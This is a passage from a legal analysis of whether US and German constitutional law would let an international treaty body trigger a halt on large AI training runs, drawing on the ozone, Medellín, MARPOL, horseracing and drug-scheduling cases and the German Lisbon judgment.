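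Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He reached that result because the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts and the decisions did not interpret any unclear treaty language. He did not mention the nondelegation doctrine. He also rejected an analogy that Randolph had found "highly suggestive", to a 1988 case in which American citizens tried to stop funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua because the International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States. Edwards distinguished that case because Congress had approved the funding by statute, and a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, whereas Congress had done nothing to override the Protocol in the ozone case. He expressly left open whether a treaty that commits the United States to accept a tribunal's rulings makes those rulings binding in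 American courts.

The most important detail for anyone drafting a halt statute is in the footnotes, which discuss "adjustments". The Protocol's members can use these to tighten the schedule for phasing out a substance without a formal amendment or a new ratification. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto", so Congress did write some of the members' future choices into American law. This is a dynamic reference, a provision that adopts another body's text, including any later changes. NRDC and the EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the court did not rule on the status of adjustments.

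It would have been much harder for the court to treat adjustments as political commitments, because the Protocol says they "shall be binding on all Parties" and the statute mentions them by name. The international lawyer John Knox raised this problem in a comment on the Opinio Juris post *NRDC v. EPA*. He observed that, by the court's own reasoning, either an adjustment would have to be a mere political commitment despite that language, or it would cause the constitutional trouble that the court was trying to avoid.

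Congress had largely removed the problem for methyl bromide itself. After the members adjusted the Protocol in 1997 to end production by 2005, Congress passed a new provision ordering the EPA to follow the schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Because of the date, Congress was adopting a schedule that already existed, and later adjustments to the Protocol could not change what it had adopted.

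A halt treaty would probably produce measures much more like adjustments than exemptions. In the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for instance, a new computing threshold takes effect without an amendment and applies to every party. If an American statute defined the treaty to include its thresholds "as adjusted", the 2006 holding would not settle whether a court could enforce a new threshold.

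### Did the court misread the statute?

Critics of the ruling say that it did. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, stressed that the Clean Air Act allows only exemptions consistent with the Protocol, and that another section forbids courts to interpret the Act so as to "abrogate the responsibilities and obligations" of the United States under it. The Protocol exempts only uses the members have agreed to, a requirement that would be pointless if the EPA could choose its own uses and amounts. Cotter also thought the highway example misleading, because the imaginary treaty never mentions speed limits, whereas the Protocol bans methyl bromide and lets its members decide the exceptions. The example also includes no American statute ordering an agency to comply.

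Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the meetings in 2003 and 2004, objected to the phrase "political commitment". In his post for Opinio Juris, he wrote that he had never heard anyone there suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force. He also did not think the members' silence about the EPA's regulation proved much, since they may have thought the EPA was complying. He proposed a middle category that the court had overlooked, in which a decision binds the United States under international law but American courts cannot enforce it.

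Knox agreed that most such decisions probably belong in that category, but he saw why the court might have been unable to use it. If the decisions were binding under the Protocol, an exemption that violated them would not be "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the statute would make them part of American law. To avoid that result, the court had to deny that they were legally binding at all.

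The best reply to the critics is that Congress defined the Protocol to include later adjustments and amendments that have entered into force, and left out other decisions. That is a respectable reason for ruling against NRDC on the conditions, especially as the members had written "should", but it is less convincing for the tonnages. The Protocol's text allows production only to the extent that the members permit it, so a regulation allowing more, such as 20,000 tons, would seem to violate the Protocol itself. The EPA had respected the tonnages, so the court could have ruled for it on the narrower ground that the members may set amounts but may not attach conditions. The *American Journal of International Law* note lists this among the questions the court did not reach. Hollis worried that the broader reasoning would let the EPA ignore the limits entirely.

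Nobody disputed that the tonnages bound American companies, because the EPA had put them into a regulation, which was a confirming act. NRDC lost because it asked the court to enforce the part of the treaty body's decision that the EPA had not adopted. If an AI treaty's domestic statute relied on an agency in the same way, the agency could still choose to stop a training run, but an outside group probably couldn't force a reluctant agency to follow the treaty body.

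### *Medellín v. Texas*

In a similar case, the Supreme Court looked to the language of the treaties. Police in Texas arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder but did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. A state court sentenced him to death. In 2004, in a case brought by Mexico, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, even if they had raised the issue too late under state rules. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment, but the Texas courts refused.

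In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Texas. All nine agreed that the International Court of Justice's judgment bound the United States internationally, but Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the six, found nothing that made it domestic law. The treaty in which the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction did not address the effect of a judgment. The duty to obey came from the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments against it. Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. He found support in the Charter's only remedy for noncompliance, which allows the winning country to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He wrote that if the judgment had automatic force in American courts, the United States would have nothing left to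 veto.

Bush's memorandum did not change the result, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. If the Senate approved an AI treaty of this kind but Congress never implemented it, the president could negotiate under it and use powers granted by other statutes, but could not rely on the treaty alone to make a treaty body's decision binding on companies.

Roberts wrote that the Court did "not suggest that treaties can never afford binding domestic effect" to international judgments. A president who wants that effect can negotiate a treaty with "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability", and the Senate can consent to it. Congress can also pass a statute that makes a whole class of judgments enforceable, as it has for awards by investment tribunals. Federal courts must treat those awards like the final judgments of a state court.

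Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the outcome, cited the Law of the Sea Convention as an example of sufficiently clear treaty text. It makes a special chamber's decisions on seabed disputes enforceable in each member country like orders of that country's highest court. He also suggested that Congress could make international judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which the political branches could intervene. His model was a fisheries statute with a 120-day wait, which would be far too long for a training run already under way.

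These examples do not quite extend to an order to halt. The statute on investment awards makes only the money they award enforceable, and Roberts noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order someone, even a private party, to act or stop acting. An order to pause a training run is such a command. Roberts was describing the rule that applies when Congress has not legislated, so a statute could change it, but the existing statutes are weaker precedents for an order trigger than they first appear.

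Roberts also wrote that an agreement to give international rulings domestic effect is valid "so long as the agreement is consistent with the Constitution", but the Court did not explain when it would be. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, reads the case as requiring unusually clear consent whenever an international body is to receive power inside the United States. The justices all seemed to assume that some legislative route existed, he notes, but they did not address the constitutional limits, which scholars still dispute.

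### Later cases

Courts have often cited the 2006 ruling, but rarely for its holding on treaty decisions, which remains largely untested after twenty years. The case-law site Go Syfert's page on the ruling, *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA, 464 F.3d 1 (D.C. Cir. 2006)*, lists 47 later cases as citing it, a few of them by mistake. The passages it quotes are mostly about whether a small increase in the risk of illness entitles someone to sue, and none of them applies the treaty holding.

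The closest later dispute concerned a dynamic reference. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, allows its members to designate coastal zones where ships must burn cleaner fuel. Designating a zone amends the treaty, and such an amendment binds each country that does not object in time. In March 2010 the members approved a North American zone, proposed by the United States and Canada, that included much of Alaska's southern coast. The secretary of state did not object, and the zone took effect for the United States in August 2011. The American statute makes it illegal to violate MARPOL, which it defines to include amendments that "have entered into force for the United States".

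Alaska expected the cleaner fuel to raise shipping costs and sued. A business group that joined the case argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to an "unaccountable international organization". The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, in *State of Alaska et al. v. Kerry et al* (2013), dismissed all the claims. It found that the Senate and Congress had consented in advance to later zones, and pointed to a long history of similar statutes, including ones on international mail and whaling. *Medellín* did not help Alaska, because in that case Congress had passed no implementing statute. The government defended the delegation by arguing that the secretary could have rejected the amendment, so an American official had the final say.

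This is the most favorable American precedent for a halt that follows a treaty body's thresholds as they change. The secretary said nothing, yet the court treated the silence as "an affirmative decision". It also held that Alaska could not challenge the wisdom of that decision, because Congress had left it to the secretary's discretion.

Still, a single trial judge issued the Alaska ruling, and it binds no other court. The United States had itself asked for the zone and could have opted out. The draft treaty's Executive Council could lower a computing threshold over the American member's objection, and the government could not then use its best argument from the Alaska case.

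### What clearer wording would do

*Medellín* gives drafters a reason to say explicitly that an international body's decisions bind domestically. But an explicit statute would also keep courts from avoiding the constitutional question as the D.C. Circuit did in its 2006 ozone ruling. Suppose Congress instead ordered the Department of Commerce to regulate large training runs "consistent with the Treaty", and an international agency then called for a pause. A court could follow the ozone ruling and treat the agency's decision as a diplomatic commitment. The statute would survive, but companies could keep training until the department acted.

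A court would find it much harder to soften the sample judgment trigger in this way. Its ban applies "while a determination by the Agency is in force", and no reasonable interpretation makes that determination irrelevant. If prosecutors charged a company that had kept training, its lawyers would argue that Congress cannot give such power to people outside the American government. The judge could not dismiss that argument for lack of standing, as the D.C. Circuit first did with NRDC's case, and would probably have to decide the constitutional question.

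## Does the US Constitution forbid giving the decision to a body outside the government?

Nothing in the Constitution expressly forbids it, and no Supreme Court case settles the question. Opponents of such a law could rely on Congress's legislative power, the treaty procedure, the rules for appointing federal officers, and the power of the courts. Their arguments are strongest against an order trigger and weakest against a finding trigger. They are also much weaker if an American official has the final say, because the Supreme Court already lets agencies take advice from outsiders on that condition.

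### Legislative power

Federal agencies routinely make binding rules. Courts reconcile this with Article I by treating an agency that follows adequate guidance from Congress as exercising executive rather than legislative power. That explanation is hard to extend to a treaty body, because the Constitution gives the executive power to the president and a council of fifteen governments does not work for the president. Clear guidance from Congress would narrow the council's task but would not make the council part of the executive branch.

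Opponents could also cite *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. The Court held that an action that changes people's legal rights in this way must pass both houses and go to the president. It would be odd if a foreign committee could change those rights when the House of Representatives cannot do so alone.

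Supporters would answer that Congress changes the companies' duties when it passes the statute, and that the outside body only supplies the event those duties depend on. This argument works well for a finding trigger. It is less convincing for a judgment trigger, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is most of the policy question. It fails for an order trigger, because the outside body chooses the company, the training run and the length of the pause.

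*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned 2012 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that most treaty bodies would pass the intelligible principle test because their tasks are narrow. In *Medellín*, for instance, the International Court of Justice was interpreting one fairly explicit article about access to consulates. The note makes an exception for treaties that members can amend without everyone's consent. It argues that if nothing constrains that power, a court might reasonably find no intelligible principle. The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to this exception because a majority of its Executive Council can lower the computing threshold. An American statute adopting the treaty's thresholds would therefore need to state their purpose and how low they may go.

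### Changes the Senate has not approved

Another objection is based on the Senate's role in approving treaties under Article II. If a treaty body later changes what the treaty requires, the Senate has not voted on the new version.

The Senate faced this problem in 2010 with New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The treaty set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments would settle compliance questions. The commission could also change the treaty's Protocol, which contained the verification rules and defined the commission's own powers. Ford (2010), in *Crying Fowl?*, objected that the new text would presumably have the same legal force as the text the Senate had approved, so American diplomats would be making law with Russian diplomats instead of with senators. The commission could not alter the treaty's basic rights and obligations,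 but Ford doubted that this limited it much, because the commission also helped decide what those were. He proposed that the Senate attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring its approval for any change to the commission's powers.

The Senate approved New START that December, and the treaty's extended term ran until February 2026, apparently without any court ruling on the objection. The treaty was a mild case of delegation because the commission could do nothing unless the United States agreed, and the limits applied to weapons the American government owned. An AI council, by contrast, could tighten a limit on private companies even if the American member voted no.

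At the permissive end of the debate, Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, would give a treaty body's decision the same rank as a federal statute if the decision does not violate the Constitution and the body has followed the treaty's rules. A new computing threshold could then become American law without any further American decision. This position is hard to reconcile with *Medellín*, in which the Court refused to give an international judgment domestic force without clear language.

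The Article II objection applies when an international body changes a treaty's terms, for example by replacing a test or lowering a threshold, but not when it only reports that a model has reached a fixed score. The objection also matters much less once Congress has passed a statute, because Congress can regulate training runs under its power over interstate commerce even without a treaty.

### The Appointments Clause

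Article II also requires the president to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them, though Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. According to a brief by the libertarian Reason Foundation in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, someone is an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". The draft AI treaty would let the Director-General lower its thresholds for thirty days. If an American statute made those thresholds binding, opponents would argue that the Director-General was an officer whom no president had nominated.

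John Yoo, a law professor, made this argument about the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The convention lets inspectors from an international organization in The Hague enter American chemical plants, which McGinnis counts among the few powers that American law already gives to foreign agents. In the implementing statute, Congress limited this power by requiring American officials to get a warrant from an American judge if a plant's owner refuses entry. Inspections have gone ahead on that basis for about twenty-five years, which is some evidence that courts will tolerate foreign officials who gather facts. It is weaker evidence that courts would tolerate an order trigger, because the inspectors cannot close a plant.

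The natural reply to Yoo is that the Appointments Clause regulates the appointment of American officers, and a foreign inspector isn't one. A federal appeals court accepted a similar reply in June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The case concerned the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress authorized in 2020 to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) concluded that the Authority is not a government entity under Supreme Court precedent, so the clause does not cover its directors. The trial judge had relied on the fact that the government neither created the Authority nor appoints its directors. On December 3, the Cato Institute's Thomas Berry (2026) took the opposite view in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

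An international AI agency would be harder to classify because the American government would help create it. But the United States would appoint only one of the fifteen council members in the draft treaty, or one of two in the later version with China. That is probably too little control to make the agency part of the American government, in which case the Appointments Clause would not apply to its staff. The staff would then count as outsiders, however, and courts have a separate and rather strict rule for outsiders who exercise government power.

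Recent law on presidential control makes an outsider's independence look more constitutionally doubtful. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of independent executive agencies from dismissal. Ilya Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that the agencies themselves are now unlawful. The ruling concerned American agencies, but the Court would probably also be wary of a Director-General whom the president can neither appoint nor dismiss.

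A body that reports a test score has little authority of its own, even if its report has large consequences. The objection is more serious for a judgment trigger and most serious for an order trigger, because giving commands to companies is ordinarily the job of federal officers.

### Judicial power

Article III gives the judicial power of the United States to federal courts, whose judges serve for life. Scholars have invoked it mainly to object to international tribunals. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), for example, panels with members from two countries made binding decisions on whether American companies were entitled to extra duties on imports sold below cost. Justice Scalia raised a similar concern when the Court heard *Medellín*, asking whether the president and Senate could take away the Court's power "to decide what the treaty obligations of the United States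 are".

Of the four, Article III poses the least risk to most halt laws, because a body that measures a model or assesses a risk is not deciding a legal case. An order addressed to one company is closer to a judgment, especially if the body first finds that the company has broken a rule. The draft treaty increases the risk because it lets only governments appeal, and only against delay. Congress could largely avoid the problem by having American courts try all violations and letting companies challenge the order there. If the statute made the foreign decision conclusive, a judge could review little more than whether the agency had issued it.

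### Is accountability at the moment of delegation enough?

Scholars have argued about these delegations since about 2000. Julian Ku would apply a stricter nondelegation doctrine to foreign delegates than to American agencies, because Americans have so little control over them. He has also suggested that courts demand a "super-strong clear statement" before concluding that Congress meant to delegate such power. Curtis Bradley proposed in 2003 that courts presume such delegations are not self-executing. A treaty body's decision would then bind the United States under international law but would not change domestic law until an American institution acted on it.

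McGinnis compares four approaches to international delegations: requiring a clear statement, prohibiting them all, permitting them all, and permitting them only by treaty. He prefers the last, though he says his essay is too short to prove it superior. He argues that international agents are harder to watch and control than domestic ones, and that undemocratic governments can influence who they are and what they decide. Since Americans can do little about this afterwards, he would require two thirds of the Senate to accept the risk beforehand. On this view, the NAFTA panels may well have been unconstitutional, because Congress approved them by ordinary majorities. A halt statute that relied on a foreign trigger without a treaty would have the same defect, even if it were perfectly clear.

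Others see no special constitutional bar. Kristina Daugirdas argued in 2007 that the nondelegation doctrine does not prevent Congress from passing laws to implement international delegations. Edward Swaine wrote in 2004 that such delegations could serve the Constitution's aim of dispersing power. He also questioned whether it matters much that a decision binds the United States only under international law, since international obligations influence what the country does anyway. McGinnis replies that many foreign actions influence American policy without becoming American law.

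The 2012 *Harvard Law Review* note would treat delegations to international bodies like delegations to American agencies. Its practical reason is that countries facing a shared problem often cannot settle every detail in advance, as with the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide. Courts have never found a workable way to decide how much discretion is too much for an American agency, and the note argues that reviewing international delegations more strictly would do more harm than good. It concedes that maximizing welfare is not the Constitution's only purpose.

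These scholars disagree about whether voters must be able to hold someone responsible only when Congress creates the power, or also each time a foreign body uses it. Daugirdas, Swaine and the note broadly treat responsibility at the start as enough. McGinnis does too, provided that the Senate's supermajority takes that responsibility. Bradley's presumption normally requires an American decision at the later stage as well, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Ku might reject the arrangement even if Congress had clearly authorized it.

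Congress can always repeal a halt, which supports the view that the Constitution permits the delegation. But repeal needs both houses and usually the president's signature, and it may take months. Voters unhappy with an American agency can elect a president who will replace its leaders. With a treaty body, a new president can only argue, withhold money or withdraw from the treaty, which are clumsy ways to reverse one decision about one training run. That difference is a reason for some extra caution about judgment and order triggers, but hardly for a complete ban.

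A newer article, *Major Questions About International Agreements*, argues against applying the nondelegation and major questions doctrines to delegations involving international agreements. Congress cannot give negotiators very precise instructions, because foreign governments must also agree to the result, and striking down an implementing law could put the United States in breach of its promises. The article is about power Congress gives to the US executive branch, so it would mainly help defend a halt law under which an American official decides.

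### The rule on private delegates

The Supreme Court has said far more about delegating power to private bodies than to foreign ones. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated.

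Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) is the closest precedent for such a trigger. The secretary of agriculture could impose federal standards on a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers there voted for them. The Court found no delegation of legislative power, because Congress had made the rule itself and merely "prescrib[ed] the conditions of its application". A foreign report that activates a ban written by Congress fits this reasoning quite well. But the growers could only accept or block a step that an American official wanted to take, whereas the foreign body in the sample halt clauses could start the ban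 even if no American official wanted it.

The 2025 telephone case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, also involved a private delegate. The Federal Communications Commission uses a nonprofit company to project the telephone fund's revenue and expenses, and the charge on carriers depends on those projections. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews and can revise its figures. The commission is "throughout, the final authority". After it publishes the charge, it has fourteen days to change it before it counts as approved. So the government can rely on its adviser's work without redoing it, or even signing a further document at the end, as long as it has a real opportunity to change the result.

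The Court also kept the two nondelegation rules separate. The ordinary rule bars laws that let an agency legislate, and the private rule bars laws that let "non-governmental entities" govern. Challengers cannot combine a weak objection under one rule with a weak objection under the other. A halt law that gave the decision to a forbidden body would therefore be invalid even if it set an excellent standard for making that decision.

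### The horseracing cases

The courts now disagree about when the government has to exercise its control. Under the original horseracing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could check only whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC lacked that power. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. Every appeals court to consider the amended version has upheld the Authority's rulemaking.

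Enforcement is still in dispute. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue, all without the FTC's prior approval. The FTC can review a sanction afterwards, but the sanction usually applies during the review. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that this enforcement arrangement was unconstitutional. Duncan compared it to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the mayor review the fines afterwards, and wrote that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

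The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous court in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court reasoned that the FTC can use its power over the rules to supervise enforcement too, as the law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *Off to the Races* (2026). The Eighth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2024. The Fifth Circuit has suspended the effect of its own ruling, so the law still applies in most of its territory.

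In May, the losing states asked the Supreme Court to hear the Sixth Circuit case, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government responded on August 28. Its response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. That wording would help the government liken the Authority to the telephone fund's adviser.

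This disagreement affects how quickly a training run could be halted. Suppose an international agency could stop a run at once, and the Department of Commerce could lift the order a week later. If courts applied the private rule, this arrangement would be unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, because the company would already have obeyed a command that no American official had approved. It would have a better chance under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning if Commerce also controlled the rules under which the agency acted. Both courts would probably accept a law under which the agency recommended a halt and Commerce ordered it.

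### Does a foreign expert body resemble a private adviser?

A foreign body resembles a private one in the respect that matters most to the Fifth Circuit, since neither holds any power under the Constitution and voters cannot remove either. But a foreign body seems less objectionable in another respect. Coal producers sought profit, whereas a network of AI safety institutes would consist of public bodies with a public purpose. The Supreme Court's phrase "non-governmental entities" also does not naturally describe an organization of governments.

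That advantage may be smaller than it looks. A Chinese official voting on an American company's training run represents a government whose companies compete with the American one, which is close to the conflict of interest in *Carter Coal*. When the Court decided in 2015 that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was governmental, it relied on the American government's control over Amtrak's board and operations. A treaty body would not count as governmental by that test, because the American government does not control it.

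No court has settled whether the private rule applies to a foreign body, so a cautious drafter would assume that it does. Under that rule, the body could test models, report scores and recommend a halt, as long as an American official could approve, reject or modify the recommendation. Rejecting it might break the treaty but would be lawful under domestic law. A trigger that depended only on the body's finding, with no American official in between, would be less secure against a constitutional challenge. Its defenders would rely on *Currin* and argue that reporting a number is not governing.

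### The Controlled Substances Act

The Controlled Substances Act has let foreign decisions activate American criminal law since 1970. It sorts drugs into five schedules with different restrictions and penalties. The government normally adds a drug only after a formal procedure with medical and scientific findings. Section 811(d)(1) removes those requirements when a treaty in effect on October 27, 1970, obliges the United States to control the drug. The attorney general then "shall issue an order" placing it in the schedule that seems most appropriate for meeting that obligation.

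The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The World Health Organization recommends a change to the treaty's own lists, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepts or rejects it by a simple majority of the members voting. The change binds each country when it receives notice. A country has ninety days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the change, and the Council's decision is final. In 2015, the UN added the synthetic opioid AH-7921 to the lists. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which acts for the attorney general, then put the drug in Schedule I, the most restrictive category, which made unauthorized possession a federal crime. The agency explained that the statute required it to control the drug.

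The 1970 date fixes which treaties apply, but the lists of drugs under them can still change, so this is a dynamic reference. In the terms used for the halt clauses, it is a judgment trigger with a confirming act, except that the attorney general must control the drug and can choose only its schedule.

This arrangement is open to most of the objections above. Foreign officials decide by majority vote, no American president appoints them, and the agency that issues the order lacks the final say that *Adkins* and the telephone case required. The provision does have a reasonable standard, because the treaty requires the World Health Organization to compare a new drug's dangers with those of drugs already listed. Criminal penalties alone do not make the provision unconstitutional either. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power under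 the same act to ban a drug temporarily to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", although in that case an American official judged the hazard.

Supporters of a halt can point out that section 811(d)(1) has operated for more than fifty years and no court has struck it down. Judges give some weight to long practice, but nobody seems to have tested the provision seriously. The United States has usually wanted strict drug controls, so it has had little reason to resist UN decisions. An AI halt would cost some of the country's richest companies a great deal of money, and they would certainly sue.

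Congress was more careful with a later drug treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. The health secretary first decides whether existing American controls on a substance are sufficient, and may object to the UN's decision.

Presidents have had doubts about foreign triggers too. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, which restricts trade in diamonds that finance wars, was to take effect once the president certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had made a supporting decision. Congress had written the whole law, and the outside bodies' decisions affected only when it began, but President George W. Bush thought that a duty to certify might unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to those bodies. He signed the act and treated the certification as a matter for his own discretion.

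## What may the German parliament approve in advance? The Lisbon judgment of 2009

The German parliament may let an outside body make binding decisions in a field that a treaty defines closely, but it may not let that body extend its own powers. If a treaty leaves the field open, parliament has to approve each new step when it comes. The Federal Constitutional Court set out these rules on June 30, 2009, in its judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganized the European Union. American courts mostly ask how much guidance the legislature gave when it passed the law, while the German judges also asked how parliament would keep control afterwards.

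### The right to vote and the core of the Basic Law

The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning starts from Article 38 of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949. Its text provides only for free and equal elections to the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament. But if the Bundestag gave away most of its powers, citizens would still elect it and the result would hardly affect how they were governed. The judges therefore treated the right to vote as a right to a parliament that still has something substantial to decide. This reasoning appears in the full text of the judgment, which follows the *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009).

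This makes it easy to sue. In the American ozone case, the environmental group had to show that the regulation would harm some of its own members. A German voter needs only a plausible argument that parliament has given away too much. The suit can also come early, as it did when dozens of members of the Bundestag and several other citizens challenged the Lisbon treaty before Germany had ratified it. The judges could therefore settle the constitutional question before the treaty bound anyone. In the United States, the same question about a halt might not reach a court until a company had to stop training.

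Article 79(3), which German lawyers call the eternity guarantee, forbids any constitutional amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, among them human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It binds even a parliamentary majority large enough to amend the rest of the constitution. Courts often weigh one constitutional principle against another, or against an urgent public need, but the judges held that nobody may weigh democracy this way. A government that handed over part of this protected core presumably could not defend itself by pointing to the danger it wanted to avert.

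Article 23 applies these ideas to the EU. It commits Germany to taking part in European integration and lets the federal legislature transfer sovereign powers to the EU by statute, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit. A transfer that changes or supplements the content of the Basic Law needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. No majority can approve a transfer that affects the core.

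The Constitutional Court enforces this last limit through identity review. It examines whether an act of an EU institution violates the protected core and, if so, declares the act inapplicable in Germany. No other German court may do this. The Court also conducts ultra vires review, in which it examines whether an EU body has exceeded the powers given to it. It applied this review in its bond-purchase judgment of 2020.

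### What parliament may not sign away

The Treaty of Lisbon, signed by the member states in December 2007, gave the EU new powers and several ways of changing its own rules without a new treaty. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the German act approving the treaty. The judges were unanimous on the result and split seven to one on the reasoning. However, they struck down part of a companion statute on parliament's rights in EU matters and barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had replaced it.

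According to the judgment, parliament may not grant a "blanket empowerment" to exercise public authority, especially one with "a direct binding effect on the national legal system". The approval act must define the EU's powers precisely enough for parliament to foresee, at least in outline, what it is agreeing to. Any transfer must also be limited in substance and, in principle, revocable. The judges therefore attached importance to a provision in the new treaty that lets a member state leave the EU without giving reasons. If the two sides reach no agreement, the state can leave two years after giving notice. Finally, no outside body may have what German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide how far its own powers extend.

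The Court did not require parliament to foresee every use of the powers it approves. The judges wrote that an approval act can "only outline a programme", and that Germany has to expect EU institutions to form their own views within that outline and to interpret their powers generously. Up to this point the German rule is fairly close to the American intelligible principle test, which also allows a delegate to fill in much of the detail.

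The German rule is stricter when a treaty provision is dynamic, meaning that an outside body can later change what the treaty contains. Germany must refuse such a provision if it amounts to a blank check. If the judges can interpret it more narrowly, Germany may accept it but must add safeguards in its own law. Parliament and the government must keep control over how the transferred powers grow for as long as the treaty lasts, so parliament's vote for the treaty does not end its duty. The Court called this duty "responsibility for integration."

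### The clauses that change EU law without ratification

Normally every member state has to ratify a change to the EU treaties. Several clauses in the Treaty of Lisbon let the governments skip that procedure by acting through the European Council, where heads of government meet, or the Council, where ministers meet. For each clause, the judges decided what Germany has to do before its representative may agree.

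| Clause | What it lets the EU do | What Germany needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Rewrite treaty provisions on internal policies, without adding powers | A statute |
| General bridging clause | Replace unanimity with majority voting in the Council, or a special legislative procedure with the ordinary one | A statute |
| Special bridging clauses | Make the same change in one named field, such as environmental policy | A vote of the Bundestag, and of the Bundesrat where state powers are affected; for family law, a statute |
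| Flexibility clause | Act without a specific power when a treaty objective requires it | A statute |
| Crime clause | Add kinds of crime for which the EU may set minimum rules | A statute |

Each clause requires the governments to agree unanimously, so Germany can block its use, but the judges did not think this protected voters enough. A minister who gives up unanimity also gives up Germany's veto over future proposals that nobody can yet foresee, and may not realize how much is being given up. The judges wanted parliament to make that decision and answer to the voters for it.

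Simplified revision covers 172 articles of the treaties, including those on the single market and the currency union. The treaty already required each revision to be approved by the member states under their own constitutions. The Court held that in Germany this approval always requires a statute, because the Bundestag had little idea of what a revision might contain, even though revisions could not add new powers.

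Under the general bridging clause, any national parliament could block a switch to majority voting by objecting within six months. The court ruled that this right to object could not replace ratification. If parliament only has a right to object, a change goes through when parliament is busy or divided, whereas ratification requires a majority in favor. The judges applied the same reasoning to a special clause on family law, which also gave national parliaments a right to object.

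The flexibility clause worried the judges more. An older version had let the EU fill gaps in its powers to serve the common market, and the Treaty of Lisbon extended it to almost every EU policy. Since nobody could predict how the clause would be used, the Court required both German chambers to ratify each use. The treaty also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to tell national parliaments about proposals under the clause, but the judges held that informing parliaments did not replace their consent.

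For the remaining special bridging clauses, the court required only a parliamentary vote on a motion, not the full procedure for a statute. The treaty itself defines the fields these clauses cover, such as worker protection, environmental policy and the EU's long-term budget. The Bundestag therefore knew, when it approved the treaty, what the subject was and that only the voting procedure might change. Parliament must still vote, and the judges expressly ruled out any deadline after which its silence would count as consent. In the Alaska shipping case, by contrast, an American judge treated the secretary of state's silence as a decision to accept the new pollution zone.

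### Powers that need no further vote, and one that parliament must keep

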